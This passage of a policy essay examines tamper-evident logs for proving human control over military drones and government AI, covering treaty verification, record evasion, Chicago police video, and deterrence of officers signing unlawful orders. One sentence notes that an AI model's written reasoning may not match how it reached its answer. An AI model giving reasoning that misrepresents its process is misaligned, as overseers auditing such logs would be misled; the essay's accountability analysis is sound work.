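3. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fired. The command must come first.
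4. Inspectors from a treaty organization periodically collect the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the attack.
5. If someone later questions an attack, the state hands over the record and the organization checks it against the fingerprint.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, added that the organization could investigate randomly chosen attacks as well as suspicious ones, such as an attack by a swarm that split into more groups than its operators could have controlled. It would wait to investigate until the information no longer mattered in battle, perhaps several months. A drone that destroys itself would first send its data to the control station. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible because armies already routinely record remote attacks.

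The scheme would reliably expose a state that altered a record or failed to produce one. It is weaker against a staged record, in which an operator presses buttons while software chooses the targets, because the fingerprint would match the staged video. Altmann acknowledges that cheating still needs systematic study and that nobody has yet built or tested the system. The proposal is designed to prove that one accountable person was in control, so checking a distributed veto would require the record to include every approver's signature.

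In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph in the draft UN text that calls for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Records like these would help inspectors check compliance with such a rule.

### Government AI logs

Many decisions about force will start in offices, where software compiles lists of targets or people to arrest. Forethought wants US law to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to designate them federal records, which agencies must preserve. It also wants software to automatically report suspicious activity to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves secret surveillance. Contracts often forbid AI suppliers to retain any data, so without such a law the agency may hold the only copy.

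Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they "think out loud" and create records as they work. That is partly right, though a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk AI, but the act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

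Records can be lost even when the law requires officials to keep them. In March 2025 the defense secretary and other senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a group on Signal, a messaging app. Some of the messages were set to delete automatically. A watchdog group sued, and a judge ordered the agencies to save what remained. The CIA later told the court that its director's phone no longer held any substantive messages from the chat.

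Someone also has to read the logs promptly. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns, "Lies can also be recorded in logs," and compares an unread log to store cameras that nobody watches until the thief has gone. Auditors need to see every entry, because a search for "attacks inside the country" could omit some attacks without the auditors noticing.

### What the log misses

The simplest way to defeat a log is to leave the attack out of it. The designers of public logs for website certificates hoped that browsers would eventually reject any certificate that was not in one. A drone could likewise refuse to arm without the 640-byte proof that its order is in the log and a root signed by four of five witnesses. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies a related step, a receipt confirming that a system has durably stored its record of a decision. Waiting for the witnesses to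 respond before launch would add seconds to a planned strike but is unworkable for missile defense, where the entry would have to be made afterward.

Someone who replaces the drone's chip can remove this check too, so auditors should also count ammunition. If the log accounts for 40 missiles and the depot is missing 52, somebody has to explain the other 12. According to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), investigators can also sometimes recover flight logs and images from a downed drone, and a drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted by itself. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and Kallenborn expects such forensic work to deter only particularly egregious uses.

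A record can be accurate even when the use of force it documents was a terrible mistake based on false information. According to a Military Times investigation cited by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish disarmament institute, the Maven targeting software had processed old data that still listed a school, apparently the one in Minab, as a military site. It had been a school for more than ten years. A log would record both the approvals and the wrong label. It would also show who had supplied the label and when anyone last checked it, which helps prevent similar mistakes.

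Destroyed hardware matters less if copies of the records exist in several places, although a drone's last video may be lost if jamming cuts off contact. Even when the hardware is gone, the witnesses' roots still prove that an entry once existed and that someone cannot produce it.

An agency can also classify the record, and a judge may accept the agency's claim that opening it would endanger the country. The fingerprint at least stops the agency from editing the record undetected while it stays secret. Cleared judges or legislators could then read it without publishing it, if the law gives them the right.

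### The cameras in Chicago

In October 2014 a Chicago police officer, Jason Van Dyke, shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald 16 times. Officers reported that McDonald had threatened them with a knife, but police dashboard camera video showed him walking away. The city withheld the video for 13 months, until a judge ordered its release. Prosecutors charged Van Dyke with murder on the day the city released it, and a jury convicted him in 2018. None of the police cars' cameras had recorded usable sound. In 2016 the local news site DNAinfo reported a police department finding that 80% of its dashboard cameras were not recording sound, because of officers' mistakes and, in some cases, deliberate damage.

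A tamper-evident log would have proved that the city had a video and had not edited it, but it would not have repaired the microphones or forced the city to publish the video. ProPublica later counted 79 killings by American police in June 2022 for which body camera footage existed. A year and a half after the killings, the public had seen footage from only 33 of them.

Evidence that police body cameras prevent violence is mixed. In 2016, Barak Ariel and colleagues published trials with eight police forces that found no overall effect on the use of force. Force fell by 37% where officers kept their cameras on as the rules required, and rose by 71% where they chose when to record. Officers who follow the rules may differ in other ways, so the cameras may not have caused the whole gap. A trial in Washington, D.C., that randomly assigned cameras among about 2,200 officers found no detectable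 effect on force or complaints.

These studies concern street policing, where officers decide in seconds. An approver at a desk has time to think about a future trial, so records may affect him more, but no one appears to have tested this. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, claims that the prospect of checks after an attack "should be a sufficient deterrent" to using banned weapons, but offers no evidence.

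### When fear of exposure deters

If a plotter asks an officer to sign an unlawful order, the officer will probably consider whether the plot will succeed, whether the record of his signature will survive, and whether anyone will prosecute him. Suppose the plot has a 50% chance of failing, the record then has a 90% chance of surviving and reaching a court, and the court has an 80% chance of punishing him. His overall risk of punishment is 36%. If the plotters could easily erase the record, and that 90% fell to 30%, his risk would be 12%.

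The record hardly matters if everyone expects the plot to succeed, because a successful usurper appoints the prosecutors. With a 10% chance of failure, the officer's risk of punishment is about 7% even with a good log. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Records should therefore deter best early in a plot, when recruits are still unsure who will win and each refusal makes failure more likely.

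Pardons matter most for abuses that fall short of a coup. A president who orders an unlawful strike and stays in office can promise to pardon everyone who signed. If an officer thinks he is 80% likely to get a pardon, a 72% risk of punishment falls to about 14%. Coup plotters who fail usually lose the power to pardon, so their promise should be worth less, but later governments sometimes forgive them. Chun Doo-hwan, who led the Gwangju crackdown of 1980, was sentenced to death in 1996. An appeals court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and he was pardoned and released in December 1997. In January 2025 President Trump granted clemency to nearly everyone charged over the attack on the US Capitol four years earlier, although video had recorded much of it.

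American presidents can pardon only federal crimes, so a president's pardon would not prevent prosecution under a state law against misusing armed machines, though federal officers might claim immunity. The president has more protection. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts and barred prosecutors from using immune acts as evidence. A log is therefore more likely to deter the people who sign than the president who asks them to.

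A usurper who captured the log could also use it to find the officers who had refused him. The army should therefore encrypt the names of officers who refuse orders and split the key among the witnesses, keeping enough of it abroad that nobody inside the country can unlock the names without help from outside.
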